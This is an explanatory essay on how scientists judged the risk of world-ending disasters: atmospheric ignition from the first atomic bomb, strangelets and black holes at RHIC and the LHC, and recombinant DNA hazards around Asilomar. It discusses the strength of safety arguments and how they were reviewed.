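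Bridgman admitted that he knew little nuclear physics, and he didn't really expect the ocean to burn. He was more afraid that the public would discover that scientists had taken such a risk on flimsy evidence, and would turn against science altogether. A more accurate calculation could answer only part of his objection, because he was asking how strong an argument should be before anyone risks the world on it.

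On 13 March, Norris Bradbury, who had succeeded Oppenheimer at Los Alamos, forwarded the letter to General Leslie Groves, the head of the Manhattan Project. Bethe's article appeared two days later. He mentioned letters from many scientists and told readers that existing bombs were "safe by enormous margins". His main answer to fears about unfamiliar conditions was that nuclei in the air and water around a bomb would collide at energies that physicists already understood. He also said that any improved bomb would need its own detailed study before a test.

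Bridgman's letter does not appear to have changed the Navy's plans. It may have prompted Konopinski, Marvin and Teller to write up their calculation, although only the timing suggests this. Their report, LA-602, came about three weeks after the underwater test on 25 July.

### Did political leaders know?

In the 2023 film *Oppenheimer*, Oppenheimer tells Groves before the test that the chance of destroying the world is "near zero", and Groves replies that "zero would be nice". Los Alamos National Laboratory has said that a version of this conversation happened, but the incident it describes is Bethe's answer to Teller. It offers no evidence of such an exchange with Groves.

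The idea reached Washington in some form. Serber complained that Compton "didn't have enough sense to shut up about it" and that the worry got into a document that went to Washington, where someone would occasionally notice it and send the question back to the physicists. Serber did not identify the document or its readers. Conant, who dealt with senior officials, also knew of the idea before the test.

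Ellsberg found no evidence that the scientists raised the matter with civilian authorities, though a spoken warning in a secret project might have left no record. None of these accounts cites a document showing that Roosevelt or Truman knowingly accepted the risk. Bethe gave the senators his assurance after the bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki.

There is better evidence that Hitler heard of a similar danger. His armaments minister, Albert Speer, wrote that the physicist Werner Heisenberg could not promise that a fission reaction would stay under control, and that Hitler was "plainly not delighted" that the Earth might become a glowing star. According to Nautilus, German scientists doubted that they could build a bomb in time to affect the war, although some people have concluded that Hitler rejected it because of the danger Speer described.

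### A correct answer from a weak process

In *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, Ord (2022) credits the physicists with taking Teller's worry seriously but criticizes the conditions under which they checked it. Wartime secrecy prevented external review, so the calculation got less outside scrutiny than a typical academic paper. The scientists also expected the bomb to benefit their country, which gave them a motive to find it safe. Ord doubts that a single nation, let alone a handful of scientists, had the right to decide for everyone that the checking was good enough.

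The physicists had every reason to get the answer right, since they would have died along with everyone else, but fear of death doesn't help people notice a mistake they all share. Ord suggests that the project could have appointed a "red team" to make the strongest possible case against going ahead, and a separate group to check whether it reached the same conclusion independently. Bethe had already played a similar role at Berkeley by attacking Teller's ideas, but the idea he was attacking was that the bomb might cause a catastrophe. There is no sign that anyone was assigned to challenge the conclusion that the test was safe.

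Despite the secrecy, physicists who already had clearance could have formed a second group to check the work. Teller arranged such a check in 1951, before the first full-scale hydrogen bomb test. According to Wellerstein, Teller asked Gregory Breit, who had led the bomb-design work before Oppenheimer, to have his group redo the ignition calculation from first principles. The group found some better ways to approach the problem and reached essentially the same conclusion.

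## How far can a proof that a disaster is impossible be trusted?

In 1999, particle physicists faced Bridgman's question about how strong a safety argument needs to be, this time in public and before the experiment started. They had one advantage over the designers of the bomb, because cosmic rays were a natural analogue of their experiment. They still made mistakes, and their critics worked out a general way to judge how much such mistakes matter.

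### Three feared disasters

Brookhaven built RHIC to smash gold nuclei together. In July 1999, shortly before the collider was due to start, Scientific American printed a letter from Walter Wagner asking whether it might create a black hole. The physicist Frank Wilczek replied that this was not credible. He added that the collider might conceivably produce "strangelets", which he compared to ice-nine, a fictional substance that freezes any ocean it touches. *The Black Hole Case* (2009) recounts that the press took up the story even though Wilczek called a strangelet disaster "not plausible".

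Protons and neutrons consist of up and down quarks. A strangelet would be a small lump of matter that also contained many strange quarks, which are heavier. Some theorists have speculated that such matter might be more stable than ordinary nuclei. If a stable strangelet had a negative charge, it would attract and absorb a nucleus, then capture electrons until it was negative again and could absorb another. This might continue until the whole Earth had become a ball about 100 metres in radius. A positively charged strangelet would be harmless, because it would repel nuclei.

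A microscopic black hole would be dangerous if it lasted long enough to settle inside the Earth and swallow matter faster than it lost energy. The third fear was vacuum decay. Physicists think empty space can exist in different states, as water can be liquid or ice. If the present state does not have the lowest possible energy, a violent collision might tip a tiny region into a lower-energy state. The change would spread at the speed of light and destroy everything it reached.

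### The Brookhaven review

Brookhaven's director asked four physicists, including Wilczek, to examine these fears. Their paper, *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC* (Jaffe, Busza and colleagues), concluded that well-established physics firmly excluded all three.

For black holes, they calculated how strong gravity would be if all of a collision's energy were squeezed into an unrealistically small space. A black hole forms when their measure of this strength reaches 1, and they got 10⁻²².

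Jaffe and colleagues gave the most attention to strangelets, small lumps of strange matter. A disaster would require strange matter to be stable in bulk, strangelets to last long enough to come to rest, the stable form to be negatively charged, and RHIC to be able to make it. They thought each of these unlikely. A strangelet could hold together only when cold, but RHIC's collisions reach more than a trillion degrees, so making one would be like producing an ice cube in a furnace. Extrapolating from how often particles clump together in weaker collisions, they estimated the chance of RHIC ever making a typical dangerous strangelet at about 2 × 10⁻³⁵.

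That estimate depends on theory, and physicists understand strange matter poorly, so the reviewers also looked at collisions in nature. In 1983 Piet Hut and Martin Rees had estimated that cosmic rays had already caused about 10⁴⁷ collisions comparable to RHIC's, close enough for any resulting vacuum decay to have reached the Earth by now. RHIC would add only about 2 × 10¹¹ over ten years. If one collision in 10⁴⁷ could set off vacuum decay, it would probably have happened already, so the chance of RHIC causing it should be no more than about 2 × 10⁻³⁶.

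The best natural evidence on the danger from strangelets came from the Moon, which has iron in its surface and no atmosphere to shield it. Iron nuclei from space have struck iron nuclei there about 10²⁸ times in five billion years, and the Moon has not turned into strange matter.

This argument is attractive because it seems to need little theory. Nobody has to know whether strange matter is stable if collisions that could produce it have already occurred in nature many more times than they will at RHIC. Biologists defended recombinant DNA similarly, by pointing out that bacteria exchange genes in nature. But a natural analogue is reassuring only if it matches the experiment in every respect that affects the danger.

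### Fast products and slow ones

Cosmic rays and colliders differ in how fast their products move. When a cosmic ray hits a stationary nucleus, whatever it creates keeps moving forward at close to the speed of light. In a collider, two beams of equal energy meet head-on, so the products may be almost at rest. A fast strangelet would probably break apart against other nuclei before it could stop. The Moon might therefore have survived billions of years of fast strangelets even if a single slow one could destroy it.

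In *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?*, Dar, De Rújula and Heinz (1999) looked for a natural process without this flaw. Two cosmic rays occasionally collide head-on in space. Any slow strangelet they made would drift among the gas until the gas collapsed into a star. The strangelet would then consume the star, releasing more energy than a supernova. Astronomers see only a few supernovae per galaxy in a thousand years. From this, Dar and colleagues calculated that fewer than one in 10¹⁹ RHIC collisions could make a dangerous strangelet, which limits the risk over ten years to about one in 50 million. They assumed that only the heaviest nuclei could make strangelets, and only at RHIC's energy or above. Both assumptions reduce the number of natural collisions that count, which weakens the limit.

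Even this argument had a loophole. A strangelet might last longer than a ten-millionth of a second but much less than the millions of years a star takes to form. In that case, one made in space would decay harmlessly, but one made at RHIC would have time to stop in the surrounding material and start growing. Jaffe and colleagues thought this scenario was contrived, but they conceded that under worst-case assumptions there was "no totally satisfactory, totally empirical limit" on the danger. They relied on theory instead, and pointed out that a hole in the cosmic-ray limits did not make strangelets more likely. Kent (2000), in *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*, found further loopholes and agreed that they did not affect the theoretical arguments.

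### How small is small enough?

Adrian Kent, a Cambridge physicist, also asked whether the limits would be low enough even if they were correct. In *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (2003), he multiplied a one in 50 million chance of disaster by the world's population of about six billion and got 120 expected deaths. He doubted that any government would approve a physics experiment that was certain to kill 120 bystanders. The weakest of the Brookhaven limits based on the Moon, about one in 100,000, allowed for 60,000 expected deaths.

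The first version of the Brookhaven review described a limit of about one in 10,000 as leaving "a comfortable margin of error". The reviewers withdrew this after Kent objected. He later guessed that they had been reassured by considering what would follow if RHIC were almost certain to make a dangerous strangelet. In that case, cosmic rays would have made at least 10,000 of them on the Moon, and the Moon would have had practically no chance of surviving. But if RHIC had one chance in 10,000 of making one, cosmic rays would have made an average of only about one on the Moon, which would still have had a 37% chance of surviving. The Moon's survival is therefore only weak evidence against a risk of that size.

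Dar and colleagues made a related mistake when they wrote that RHIC could safely run for 500 million years. If the risk were as high as their limit allowed, running it for that long would more likely than not destroy the Earth.

Alvaro De Rújula, one of the three, called it "absurd" to multiply the probability by the population. That would have been a fair objection to a prediction of 120 deaths, but Kent stressed that his figures were upper limits and that the true risk might well be zero. He argued that the limits could not justify the experiment by themselves, though several physicists had suggested they could. For comparison, he used the British rules for radioactive waste, which roughly speaking do not allow a risk above one in a million per year of killing about five people. Applying the same standard to the risk of killing everyone on Earth would require a risk below 10⁻¹⁵ per year,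 about two million times stricter than the limit from supernovae. Others proposed accepting any risk smaller than that of a giant asteroid impact, but Kent replied that an existing danger does not entitle anyone to impose a new one.

### What survivors cannot count

The limit on vacuum decay had a different weakness, because it relied on someone being alive to calculate it. *Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem* (2007) uses a simple model to show why this is a problem. Suppose, for illustration, that a catastrophe strikes half of all planets that could produce intelligent life, and that only a tenth of the stricken planets go on to produce it. Out of every 20 planets, the ten that escape will have observers, and so will one of the ten that were struck. Only one of these 11 planets has traces of a catastrophe for its observers to find, which suggests a rate of about 9% when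 the true rate is 50%. If the catastrophe always prevents observers from appearing, no observers will find traces of it, however common it is.

Tegmark and Bostrom tried to get round this in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?* (2005) by looking for things whose destruction would have left people alive to notice. The other planets of the solar system have not collapsed, and many stars are more than ten billion years old. This is good evidence against natural strangelets and black holes. It does not help with vacuum decay, because that would arrive at the speed of light and give no warning.

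Tegmark and Bostrom used the Earth's formation date, about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang, to estimate how often vacuum decay could occur. If decay were common, few regions of space would stay intact for that long, and most observers would live on planets that formed much earlier. They calculated with 99.9% confidence that such catastrophes happen less than about once in a billion years in any one place. They combined this limit with the Brookhaven review's estimate that nature produces at least a thousand times as many dangerous events as a collider would, and concluded that the risk from colliders was below one in a trillion per year.

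Kent disagreed in *Comments on an argument of Tegmark and Bostrom*. If catastrophes strike planets at a constant rate, a planet that formed late is as likely to survive its first few billion years as one that formed early, so the date of the Earth's formation is not evidence about the rate. This is correct for asteroids and strangelets, which cannot destroy a planet that doesn't exist yet. But vacuum decay could ruin a region before any planet formed there, so Tegmark and Bostrom's argument still seems to work for the disaster for which it was most needed. Kent's other objection is harder to answer. Under the Brookhaven review's more cautious assumptions, natural collisions outnumber the collider's by a factor of ten rather than a thousand, which would weaken the limit to about one in ten billion per year.

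### How white dwarfs closed the gap

By the time CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, was completing the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), most critics had shifted their attention to black holes. Jaffe and colleagues had assumed that gravity works the same way at all distances, and had written that creating strong gravity in a collider was "a pipe dream" for the foreseeable future. Two years later, according to Johnson (2017), in *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research*, two teams of theorists showed that the LHC might create black holes if space has extra dimensions, hidden at everyday scales, that make gravity much stronger over tiny distances.

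CERN's first safety report, in 2003, relied on Hawking radiation, a process that should make black holes lose energy and very small ones disappear almost instantly. But nobody has observed Hawking radiation from a black hole, and in 2004 a pioneer of the theory questioned it. CERN commissioned further work on what would happen if the theory were wrong.

*Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (Ellis, Giudice and colleagues, 2008) first compared the LHC's collisions with those that cosmic rays cause naturally. Physicists expected about 10¹⁷ proton collisions in each of the LHC's two main detectors over its lifetime. More than 3 × 10²² cosmic rays with at least the equivalent energy have hit the Earth. Cosmic rays have therefore caused about 100,000 times as many such collisions on the Earth as the whole LHC programme would, and about a billion times as many on the Sun.

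The difference in speed mattered because a fast black hole might pass straight through a planet. Giddings and Mangano (2008), in *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes*, showed that whether it does depends on its electric charge. Most black holes made in cosmic-ray collisions would start out charged, because the quarks that form them are charged. Electric forces would then stop the lighter ones inside the Earth and the heavier ones inside the Sun. Since the Earth and Sun have survived, charged black holes must be harmless or nonexistent.

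A neutral black hole would feel only gravity and could escape from both the Earth and the Sun. A dangerous black hole would therefore have to lose its charge without evaporating. It should lose its charge through a process that closely resembles Hawking radiation, which would make it evaporate, and nobody has a consistent theory in which one happens without the other. Giddings and Mangano still assumed that a black hole could lose its charge without evaporating, and looked for something dense enough to stop a neutral one.

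They found it in white dwarfs, burnt-out stars that pack roughly the mass of the Sun into a ball about the size of the Earth. The rest of the argument depends on the distance at which gravity returns to its ordinary strength. If this distance is less than about 20 nanometres, a black hole would grow so slowly that the Earth would outlast the Sun. If it is more than about 1.5 nanometres, black holes made by cosmic rays would have consumed white dwarfs long before they reached their known ages, which exceed a billion years. The two ranges overlap, so every possible distance falls into at least one.

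Giddings and Mangano consistently chose assumptions that would overstate the danger. They used the fastest plausible growth inside the Earth and the slowest inside a star. They also assumed that cosmic rays are mostly heavy nuclei, which would make fewer black holes than protons of the same energy. Neutron stars, which are far denser than white dwarfs, provided a further check. Neither kind of star raises the survivor problem, since people would still be here to notice if such stars were missing.

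For strangelets, Ellis and colleagues could use measurements from RHIC itself. The particles from its collisions matched a simple model of a furnace at about 1.6 trillion degrees, which supported the ice-cube argument. Copper nuclei are close to iron in size, and collisions between them fitted the same model as collisions between gold nuclei, so treating the Moon's iron as a stand-in for gold had been reasonable. Like Oak Ridge's measurements of nitrogen, these results tested the reasons behind the original judgment.

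Johnson, a legal scholar, is less impressed. He sees a pattern in which theorists undermined confident assurances and CERN then replaced them, and he notes that about half of the world's particle physicists use CERN for their research. In 2010 Ellis said that there was no scientific motivation for the safety reviews and called them "a foregone conclusion". This is a reason to want people with no stake in the collider to check the white-dwarf calculation, though it doesn't show that the calculation is wrong. The astrophysicist Rainer Plaga published objections, and Johnson writes that Giddings and Mangano answered only some of them.

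### The chance that the argument is wrong

Ord and colleagues asked how much confidence even a very good safety argument can justify. Let X be the disaster and A the statement that the argument is sound. The probability of disaster is then

P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A)

P(X|A) is the probability of disaster if the argument is sound, and P(X|not A) is the probability if it is flawed. A safety report normally gives only P(X|A).

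Suppose a report puts the risk of disaster at one in a billion, but there is one chance in a thousand that its argument is flawed and, if it is, one chance in a thousand of disaster. The case where the argument is sound adds just under one in a billion to the total risk, and the case where it is flawed adds one in a million. The total is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the reported figure. Nearly all of it comes from the possibility of error, so lowering the report's own estimate would hardly change the total.

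Arguments may fail more often than one time in a thousand. A study of biomedical papers estimated that journals would retract between one in a thousand and one in a hundred papers if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones, and papers can contain serious errors without being retracted. The argument by Dar and colleagues needed about 30 steps. If each step had one chance in 10,000 of containing a mistake, the whole argument would have about a 0.3% chance of failing.

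To estimate the chance that an argument is sound, Ord and colleagues divide the argument into its theory, model and calculations. Lord Kelvin's theory failed when he used the Earth's loss of heat to calculate that it was 20 to 40 million years old, because nobody yet knew that radioactivity was warming it. A model can fail even when the theory is sound. The designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test, for example, left an important reaction out of their model. Calculations fail through ordinary slips, such as the mix-up between metric and imperial units that led NASA to lose a Mars probe in 1999. The probability that an argument is sound is the probability that its theory is adequate, times the probability that its model is adequate given that theory, times the probability that its calculations are correct.

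Mistaken theory is a particular worry with colliders, because physicists build them to explore what current theories don't explain. The Oxford Uehiro Centre's blog post *These are not the probabilities you are looking for*, published before the LHC started, notes that late nineteenth-century physicists would have said an experiment had no chance of bending space and time. The argument from white dwarfs is less vulnerable to such surprises than the argument from Hawking radiation, because it relies mostly on how matter behaves at distances where physicists have tested their theories well.

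Ord and colleagues applied the formula to the LHC. If society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths, and the chance of a serious flaw in the safety argument was one in 10,000, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15%. They found no argument in the safety report for a figure that low and called for more analysis before the collider started.

That last probability is the weakest part of their case. Retraction rates suggest how often arguments are flawed, but not how often a flaw conceals a real danger. Even if the supernova argument failed completely, a strangelet disaster would still require all four of the unlikely conditions that Jaffe and colleagues listed. Tegmark and Bostrom found a real flaw, as did Kent, but neither gave a new reason to expect a disaster. A physicist could reasonably put the figure far below 0.15%. But that is a judgment about how strange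 the world might be, and Ord and colleagues were right that a safety report should defend it openly.

Ord and colleagues argue that although any safety argument might be wrong, this doesn't make every assurance worthless. Nobody can describe a plausible way for a falling pencil to destroy the world, so holding on to the pencil seems just as likely to be disastrous as dropping it. Where there is a plausible danger, a second argument can reduce the remaining doubt if it is independent of the first. If two fully independent arguments each have a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million.

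Real arguments are seldom fully independent. Kent noted that the cosmic-ray limits on strangelets use assumptions from the theory they are meant to back up, so one mistake could undermine both. Ord and colleagues thought that Giddings and Mangano had done better. Each of Giddings and Mangano's arguments about black holes covers some of the cases in which the previous one fails. If black holes do not evaporate, they should also keep their charge, so the Earth and the Sun would have stopped any that cosmic rays produced, and both have survived. If the black holes somehow lose their charge as well, the survival of white dwarfs is still evidence that they are not dangerous.

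### The record so far

RHIC began colliding nuclei in 2000. The LHC started up in 2008 and reached collision energies of 8 trillion electronvolts in its first years, 13 trillion in 2015, and 13.6 trillion in 2022. Neither has caused any of the feared disasters.

The LHC had ordinary accidents. In a 2007 test, a magnet assembly burst because its designers had overlooked "some very simple balance of forces", in the words of the director of the laboratory that built it. The mistake had also gone unnoticed in four engineering reviews. The next year, a faulty electrical connection damaged 53 magnet units and released six tons of helium into the tunnel. Different people made the safety argument about black holes, but the magnet failure shows that experts can miss an elementary mistake even after several rounds of checking.

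The Large Hadron Collider's years of operation without a disaster add little evidence that it can't destroy the world. Cosmic rays had already produced far more collisions, and a slow disaster might not be visible yet. In some scenarios that Giddings and Mangano considered, a black hole trapped inside the Earth would take tens of thousands of years to consume it, so the main evidence against that outcome is still the age of white dwarfs.

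## Why did the fears about recombinant DNA fade?

In the early 1970s, biologists had no way to calculate whether recombinant DNA was dangerous and could only describe how a disaster might happen. A researcher would put a foreign gene into *Escherichia coli* (*E. coli*), a bacterium that grows easily in the laboratory and commonly lives in the human gut. The gene might come from a virus that causes tumours, produce a toxin or make the bacterium resistant to antibiotics. Someone in the laboratory might then swallow some of the bacteria, because researchers still sucked cultures into glass tubes by mouth. If the bacteria survived in the gut, or passed the new gene to other bacteria that did, they might spread from person to person and cause cancer, poisoning or untreatable infections.

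An epidemic would require all of these steps. By 1979 researchers had tested several of them and found that the usual laboratory strain of E. coli was very bad at living in people and at delivering viral genes to an animal's cells. These results are the best reason to think the fears were mistaken, but some of the reassurances scientists gave at the time went beyond them. Scientists, politicians and companies also had other reasons to want the controversy to end.

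### The experiment that Berg put off

In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, was preparing to join bacterial genes to SV40, a monkey virus. SV40 causes tumours in hamsters and can make human cells in a dish look like tumour cells. Berg wanted to see whether the virus could carry the genes into animal cells, and his student Janet Mertz also wanted to know whether the combined DNA would copy itself inside E. coli. Mertz described the plan that June at a workshop at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York, and Robert Pollack, a microbiologist there, telephoned Berg to object. *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991) describes Pollack's alarm at the idea of putting such a virus's genes into a bacterium that grows in people's intestines.

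Berg spent the next few months asking other scientists what they thought. After he lectured at a summer school in Sicily, about eighty people sat up until midnight drinking beer and arguing about the hazards, according to *Asilomar Across the Atlantic*. In the autumn he postponed putting the virus's genes into E. coli.

Researchers already had some reassuring evidence about SV40. Manufacturers had grown early polio vaccine in monkey kidney cells, and some batches contained the virus. In January 1973, two years before the famous Asilomar conference, about a hundred scientists met there to discuss tumour viruses. They reviewed what was known about people who had received the contaminated vaccine and found no sign of a change in cancer rates, although it would take a fuller search to be sure.

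Scientists disagreed about how much danger was tolerable. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* quotes Francis Black of Yale, who thought that scientists trying to control cancer should accept some risk, even if five or ten people died. James Watson, who had helped discover the structure of DNA, answered that the dead could easily be people with no connection to the research.

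### A voluntary pause

Gene splicing soon became much easier. An enzyme called EcoRI cuts DNA so that the ends are "sticky" and will join to any other DNA cut the same way. Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen used it to combine two plasmids, small rings of DNA that bacteria can copy and sometimes pass to one another. Each plasmid carried resistance to a different antibiotic, and E. coli given the combined ring resisted both. When Boyer described this at a conference in June 1973, someone in the audience called out that they could now combine any DNA. The participants voted to ask the US National Academy of Sciences to look into the hazards, and the Academy put Berg in charge.

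By then other laboratories were asking for plasmids, and some planned the same tumour-virus experiment that Berg had given up. "I was really shocked," he recalled in Time's *Doomsday*.

In July 1974, Berg and ten colleagues, including Baltimore, Boyer, Cohen and Watson, published a letter, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, asking scientists everywhere to put off two types of experiment. The first type gave bacteria antibiotic resistance or toxin genes that those bacteria did not already have, or created new combinations of resistance to medically useful antibiotics, unless plasmids with the same combinations already existed in nature. The second type joined DNA from tumour viruses or any other animal virus to DNA that could copy itself in a new host. Berg and his colleagues also urged researchers to think carefully before putting ordinary animal DNA into bacteria, because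 it often contains sequences that also occur in tumour viruses.

The signers admitted that they were acting on "potential rather than demonstrated risk", because hardly anyone had done experiments on the hazards. Many scientists protested, but everyone observed the pause, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*.

### What the scientists agreed at Asilomar

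About 150 molecular biologists from the United States and 12 other countries met at Asilomar in February 1975 to decide whether to end the pause. They knew much more about genes than about infectious disease. Ephraim Anderson, a British bacteriologist who had dealt with epidemics of intestinal infection, asked the members of one panel to raise their hands if they had experience with organisms that cause epidemics. They sheepishly admitted that they probably all had too little.

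Anderson and another British bacteriologist, H. Williams Smith, presented evidence that K-12, the E. coli strain used in most laboratories, was unlikely to pass plasmids to other gut bacteria. The panel that Anderson had embarrassed had also considered how hard it would be to turn K-12 into a dangerous germ. Fredrickson thinks the debate moved too fast for participants to reflect on any of this. So some of the information that later calmed the fears was available at the conference, but the people who understood it best were a minority.

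Watson now wanted to end the pause without the strict categories the panel had proposed. Maxine Singer, one of the organizers, asked what had changed in the six months since he signed the letter. Sydney Brenner, a molecular biologist from Cambridge, England, asked whether anyone believed the work carried absolutely no hazard. He persuaded many of those present to rely on "biological containment", meaning the use of bacteria and plasmids that could not survive outside the laboratory. Andrew Lewis, a virologist, thought his own panel was too relaxed and wrote a minority report, which only he signed, saying that work with animal viruses should wait until such bacteria and plasmids existed. A group called Science for the People sent an open letter, which the conference did not formally discuss, arguing that molecular biologists could not wisely regulate the work alone.

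The participants had strong reasons to reach an agreement. Alexander Capron, one of several lawyers who addressed them, recalled in Michigan Public's *50 years after a seminal conference, big questions about biotechnology remain* (2025) that most were excited about the experiments they would soon be doing. The lawyers warned them that they could be sued and that government officials might write the rules. On the last morning, Berg called for a show of hands on a provisional statement. Only four or five people voted against it, including Watson, the bacterial genetics pioneer Joshua Lederberg, and Cohen, who objected to approving wording he had not seen.

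The organizers' *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* recommended that most experiments go ahead with precautions matched to the estimated risk. The least worrying experiments required only that researchers wear laboratory coats, disinfect waste and keep food out of the room. The next level prohibited pipetting by mouth. Moderate-risk work required gloves, air pressure that kept germs from drifting out of the room, and bacteria less able to grow outside the laboratory. The most dangerous permitted work required airlocks, showers and thoroughly tested weakened bacteria. The statement recommended postponing a few experiments, including those using DNA from highly dangerous germs or toxin genes, and cultures of more than 10 litres that might make harmful products.

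The organizers wrote that these assignments were provisional and that many of the hazards might turn out to be less serious or less likely than they suspected. They also wrote that little was known about how well laboratory bacteria survived in the outside world, and even less about whether foreign DNA would help or hinder them.

### The guidelines and the dispute in Cambridge

The National Institutes of Health (NIH) funded most of this research in the United States, so it could impose rules as a condition of funding. Its director, Donald Fredrickson, issued guidelines in June 1976. They set four levels of physical containment, P1 to P4, and three levels of biological containment, EK1 to EK3. EK1 meant ordinary E. coli K-12 with plasmids that did not readily move to other bacteria. EK2 required a weakened strain whose chance of keeping the foreign DNA alive outside the laboratory was below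 one in 100 million per cell. EK3 required further tests in animals and people to confirm this.

Roy Curtiss, a microbiologist at the University of Alabama, built the first weakened strain that NIH approved for EK2. It needed nutrients that are scarce in the gut, and bile damaged it. Curtiss had been among the most cautious people in the field. A month after the 1974 letter, he sent colleagues a 16-page memorandum arguing for tighter restrictions on some of the work.

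The prominent biochemist Erwin Chargaff objected that NIH had a conflict of interest because it would regulate research it also funded, according to the National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981*. The dispute became much more public in Cambridge, Massachusetts, where Harvard University wanted to build a P3 laboratory. At a city council hearing in the summer of 1976, Maxine Singer and the Harvard biologist Mark Ptashne defended the research. The National Library of Medicine's *Engineering the Genes* lists the scientists Jonathan King, George Wald and Ruth Hubbard among the critics.

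The council halted the riskier experiments and appointed a review board made up mostly of non-scientists. After months of questioning experts from both sides, the board recommended allowing the work with somewhat stricter precautions than NIH required, and the council agreed in early 1977. The board could not run its own experiments to test the guidelines, but its members had no research careers at stake and stood to gain little from a favourable answer. The physicists at Los Alamos never had a review by such people.

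The guidelines also made it harder to find out whether they were necessary. At Asilomar, scientists had realized that some of the experiments they feared most were the ones that could show whether the fears were justified. NIH had promised to revise the rules as evidence came in but had not specified how, and two and a half years passed before it revised them. Fredrickson regrets this in *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States* and says the people who wrote the rules should have consulted more experts on infection.

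### Testing whether K-12 could live in people

The E. coli strain K-12 came from a patient at Stanford in the 1920s. After decades in rich laboratory cultures, it had lost some of the surface molecules that help wild E. coli live in the gut. In trials that Anderson and Smith published in 1975, volunteers swallowed billions of K-12 bacteria, and the strain disappeared from their stools within about a week. It also passed few plasmids to the bacteria already living in their guts.

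These results made two steps in the feared chain of events seem less likely. A laboratory worker who swallowed some K-12 would probably carry it for only a few days, and during that time the foreign gene would have little chance of moving into a hardier bacterium. But the trials involved only a few healthy people. Somebody taking antibiotics has fewer competing gut bacteria, so K-12 might last longer in them if the foreign gene made it resistant to the same drug.

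In June 1977, specialists in gut bacteria and epidemics met in Falmouth, Massachusetts, and agreed unanimously that inserting pieces of foreign DNA could not turn K-12 into a germ that causes epidemics. To cause an epidemic, a gut bacterium has to reach a new host, survive stomach acid, persist in the intestine, do harm and then spread again. K-12 lacked most of these abilities, which depend on many genes working together, so one added fragment would not supply them.

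This was a stronger argument than the absence of accidents, because it gave a reason why K-12 should be safe even with genes nobody had tried yet. But it was narrower than people made it sound. A bacterium might make a laboratory worker ill without causing an epidemic, and a gene that was harmless in K-12 might be dangerous if it reached a wild strain.

### The polyoma experiments

The fear about tumour viruses was that K-12 might survive in the gut long enough for viral DNA to escape into a person's cells, even if the bacteria never caused an epidemic. Two NIH scientists, Wallace Rowe and Malcolm Martin, led a direct test of this with polyoma, a virus that infects mice very easily and can give them tumours.

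The researchers inserted polyoma's DNA into a plasmid and grew it in weakened K-12. They gave the bacteria to mice by mouth or by injection, then tested the mice for antibodies that would reveal an infection. They also joined the viral DNA to a phage, a virus that infects bacteria, to see whether it was a better carrier. They worked in a laboratory with the highest level of containment. Opponents sued to stop the study, but in March 1978 a federal court refused to block it.

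The results appeared in 1979. Mice that ate or were injected with bacteria carrying the viral DNA did not become infected. The most active combinations of phage and viral DNA could cause infection when injected, but they were at least ten million times less infectious than polyoma itself. The virus's genes were therefore far less dangerous in bacteria than in the virus, which many laboratories already handled.

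In December 1979 two critics, Rosenberg and Simon, argued in *Nature* that the phage experiments had not ruled out the danger. The injections had shown that viral DNA copied in bacteria could still start an infection in an animal, though very inefficiently. That matters most for a virus that is hard to catch in its natural form, because bacteria might give it a new route into the body. But the bacteria themselves had not infected any mice, so the route looked very poor.

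Another discovery showed that an accident with random animal DNA was less likely than the Asilomar participants had feared. They had worried about "shotgun" experiments, in which researchers put random fragments of an animal's DNA into bacteria, partly because a fragment might make something toxic. In 1977 biologists found that animal genes contain long interruptions, which a cell has to edit out before it can make the right protein. Bacteria cannot do this editing, so most such fragments would make nothing useful to the bacterium or harmful to anyone else. Researchers can remove the interruptions first, as they do to make human insulin in bacteria, but then they know which gene they are using.

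### Had nature already done the experiment?

Some people had worried that moving genes between species would cross a barrier that evolution had maintained. Berg and Singer write in *The recombinant DNA controversy* (1995) that this concern largely disappeared as scientists learned that such exchanges happen in nature. In 1977, Cohen and Shing Chang reported that EcoRI could cut and join foreign DNA inside living bacteria as well as in a test tube. However, they had treated the bacteria to make them take up the DNA, so the experiment showed that this could happen in a cell but not how often it happened in the wild.

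This natural analogue is weaker evidence of safety than cosmic rays were for colliders. Nobody could count how often a gut bacterium had picked up a gene from a monkey virus, and laboratories could produce trillions of copies of a gene combination that might be extremely rare in nature.

Natural gene exchange is not always harmless either. Bacteria in hospitals pass antibiotic resistance to one another on plasmids. In 1982 doctors identified E. coli O157:H7, a strain that causes severe bloody diarrhoea and sometimes kidney failure. Its ancestors had acquired toxin genes naturally from phages. The signers of the 1974 letter had feared something close to this, that a gut bacterium would gain a toxin gene it had not previously carried. They were right that such a combination could kill people, but they overestimated the chance of creating one by accident in K-12, which is much worse than O157:H7's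 ancestors at living in the gut.

### Why the scientists changed their minds

By 1977 some of the scientists who wrote the 1974 letter had concluded that their fears were exaggerated. They cited more than 250 studies in which researchers had made recombinant DNA without any sign of harm, the evidence on K-12, and findings that unaltered bacteria generally outcompeted altered ones. Curtiss (1977) had also come to this view about K-12 and wanted NIH to relax the rules for it. His change of mind carries particular weight because he had called for tighter restrictions three years earlier and had spent much of the time since studying how the strain survives.

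The 250 studies proved little by themselves. If each had carried a 1% risk of an accident, there would still have been about an 8% chance of seeing none. The biology of K-12 was much better evidence, because it gave a reason to expect accidents to be rare.

The scientists who wrote the letter also had a political motive for speaking up when they did. Between 1976 and 1979, members of Congress introduced twelve bills to regulate the research, some with heavy penalties, and the scientists' statements about safety were part of a campaign against them. None of the bills passed. Some people outside the laboratories were still worried. That autumn, Park and Thacher (1977) wrote of "grim hazards" in *Dealing With Experts*, an article in the magazine of Science for the People.

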